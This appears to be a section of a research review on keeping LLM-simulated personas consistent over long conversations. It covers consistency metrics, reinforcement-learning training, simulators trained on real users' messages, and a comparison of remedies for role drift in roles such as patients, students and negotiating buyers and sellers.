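In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to contradict its role less often. The model played patients discussing their mental health, students with a preferred way of learning, and strangers getting to know each other. An LLM judge scored pairs of texts as consistent (1) or inconsistent (0), and the researchers built three measures from these scores.

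Prompt-to-line consistency compares each of the agent's $T$ replies $r_t$ with its role description $P$:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

Line-to-line consistency compares each reply with the agent's own earlier ones, and a single contradiction is enough for the reply to score 0:

$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

For Q&A consistency, the judge writes $K$ multiple-choice questions about the role, and the agent answers them at each point in the conversation:

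$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat a_{t,k})$$

Here $a_k$ is the correct answer according to the role description and $\hat a_{t,k}$ is the agent's answer at turn $t$.

Any of the three consistency measures can serve as a reward between 0 and 1 for each reply. Abdulhai and colleagues used prompt-to-line consistency to train Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning. The score rose by 58.5% for the strangers, 37.6% for the patients and 20.6% for the students, more than with two other training methods. The trained model also stayed consistent in longer conversations of up to 60 turns.

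These gains must be relative, because the untrained model already scored 0.62, 0.66 and 0.82. If those were the starting points, training raised the scores to about 0.98, 0.90 and 0.99.

The untrained agents had received reminders of their roles at every step, and the software discarded and regenerated replies in which an agent forgot its role. Training therefore fixed failures that reminders had not, as we would expect if the models' default assistant behavior were the obstacle. The patient role fits this explanation best, since untrained models tend to play a depressed patient who recovers after a few kind words.

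In other failures, the model invented details that contradicted its role, rather than drifting back to being a helpful assistant. In one conversation, an untrained model was playing Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability at a brewery, but in its first message it claimed to be from the Pacific Northwest and to work in search and rescue. An improved score does not show how much of the gain came from preventing such inventions.

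The reward would need changing before anyone used it to train an opponent. The judge compared each line with the role description without seeing the conversation, so a patient who had good reason to feel better could lose points. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes. The same reward could discourage a bargainer from making even sensible concessions.

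The same judge supplied the reward and measured the improvement. Human raters agreed with the judge on prompt-to-line consistency 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the task. Their ratings of some of the trained model's conversations also showed an improvement.

### Learning from real users

Some researchers train a model to write the user's side of real conversations so that it doesn't default to acting as an assistant. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that better assistants made worse simulated users. GPT-4o scored 57.4% on coding and mathematics tasks when their trained model played the user, and 74.6% with an ordinary simulated user. The trained model was evidently harder to help, even without instructions to be difficult.

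*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) used simulated users to train assistants. Giving a role-playing model a persona produced better assistants, but not as good as those trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages. A larger model helped only when it had been trained on those messages. This is further evidence that how well a model keeps a role depends more on what it was trained to be than on how capable it is.

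Simulators trained this way are harder to adapt to new profiles, according to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026). A company that wants to test its sales agent against a dozen kinds of difficult customer can write a dozen prompts in an afternoon, but a trained simulator might play one of those customers convincingly and respond poorly to instructions for the others.

### Remedies and hostile roles

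None of these studies gave an agent an openly hostile role. The table sets their remedies beside those tested in earlier experiments.

| Remedy | Roles in the test | What it helped to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompt or short reminder | Students with ADHD | Visible symptoms, in part |
| Specific correction | Students with ADHD | Visible symptoms, for the most part |
| Relabelled transcript | Clients seeking advice | The client's voice and point of view |
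| Steering towards the user's role | Mathematics students | Writing style |
| Consistency training | Patients, students, strangers | Agreement with the role description |
| Stating the role before each reply | Buyers and sellers | Voice and point of view |
| Split-softmax | Characters, languages, formats | Obedience to the prompt |
| Bargaining training | Buyers | The aim of paying less |

Of the remedies in the table, only bargaining training was tested for whether it helped an agent do better against a party with opposing goals. However, the buyer was not told to be unpleasant. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not report whether stating the role before each reply led to better deals.

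The methods in Jun and colleagues' study and *The Rise of Darkness* involved immoral characters, but neither result shows whether a model would keep playing a villain throughout a long conversation.

Ko and Geiping cite a 2024 study by Baltaji and colleagues in which instructions to debate made agents' personas less stable. A reminder to keep arguing might therefore fail in cases where a reminder about a specific price would work.

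The specific correction looks easiest to adapt to an opponent with a measurable aim. In a negotiation, software can calculate how much bargaining room the seller has given up, without a judge to assess the seller's manner. It could then instruct the seller to hold its price until the buyer raises their offer. The target would have to come from the assigned role, because a target based on the seller's own first offer would preserve a soft opening.
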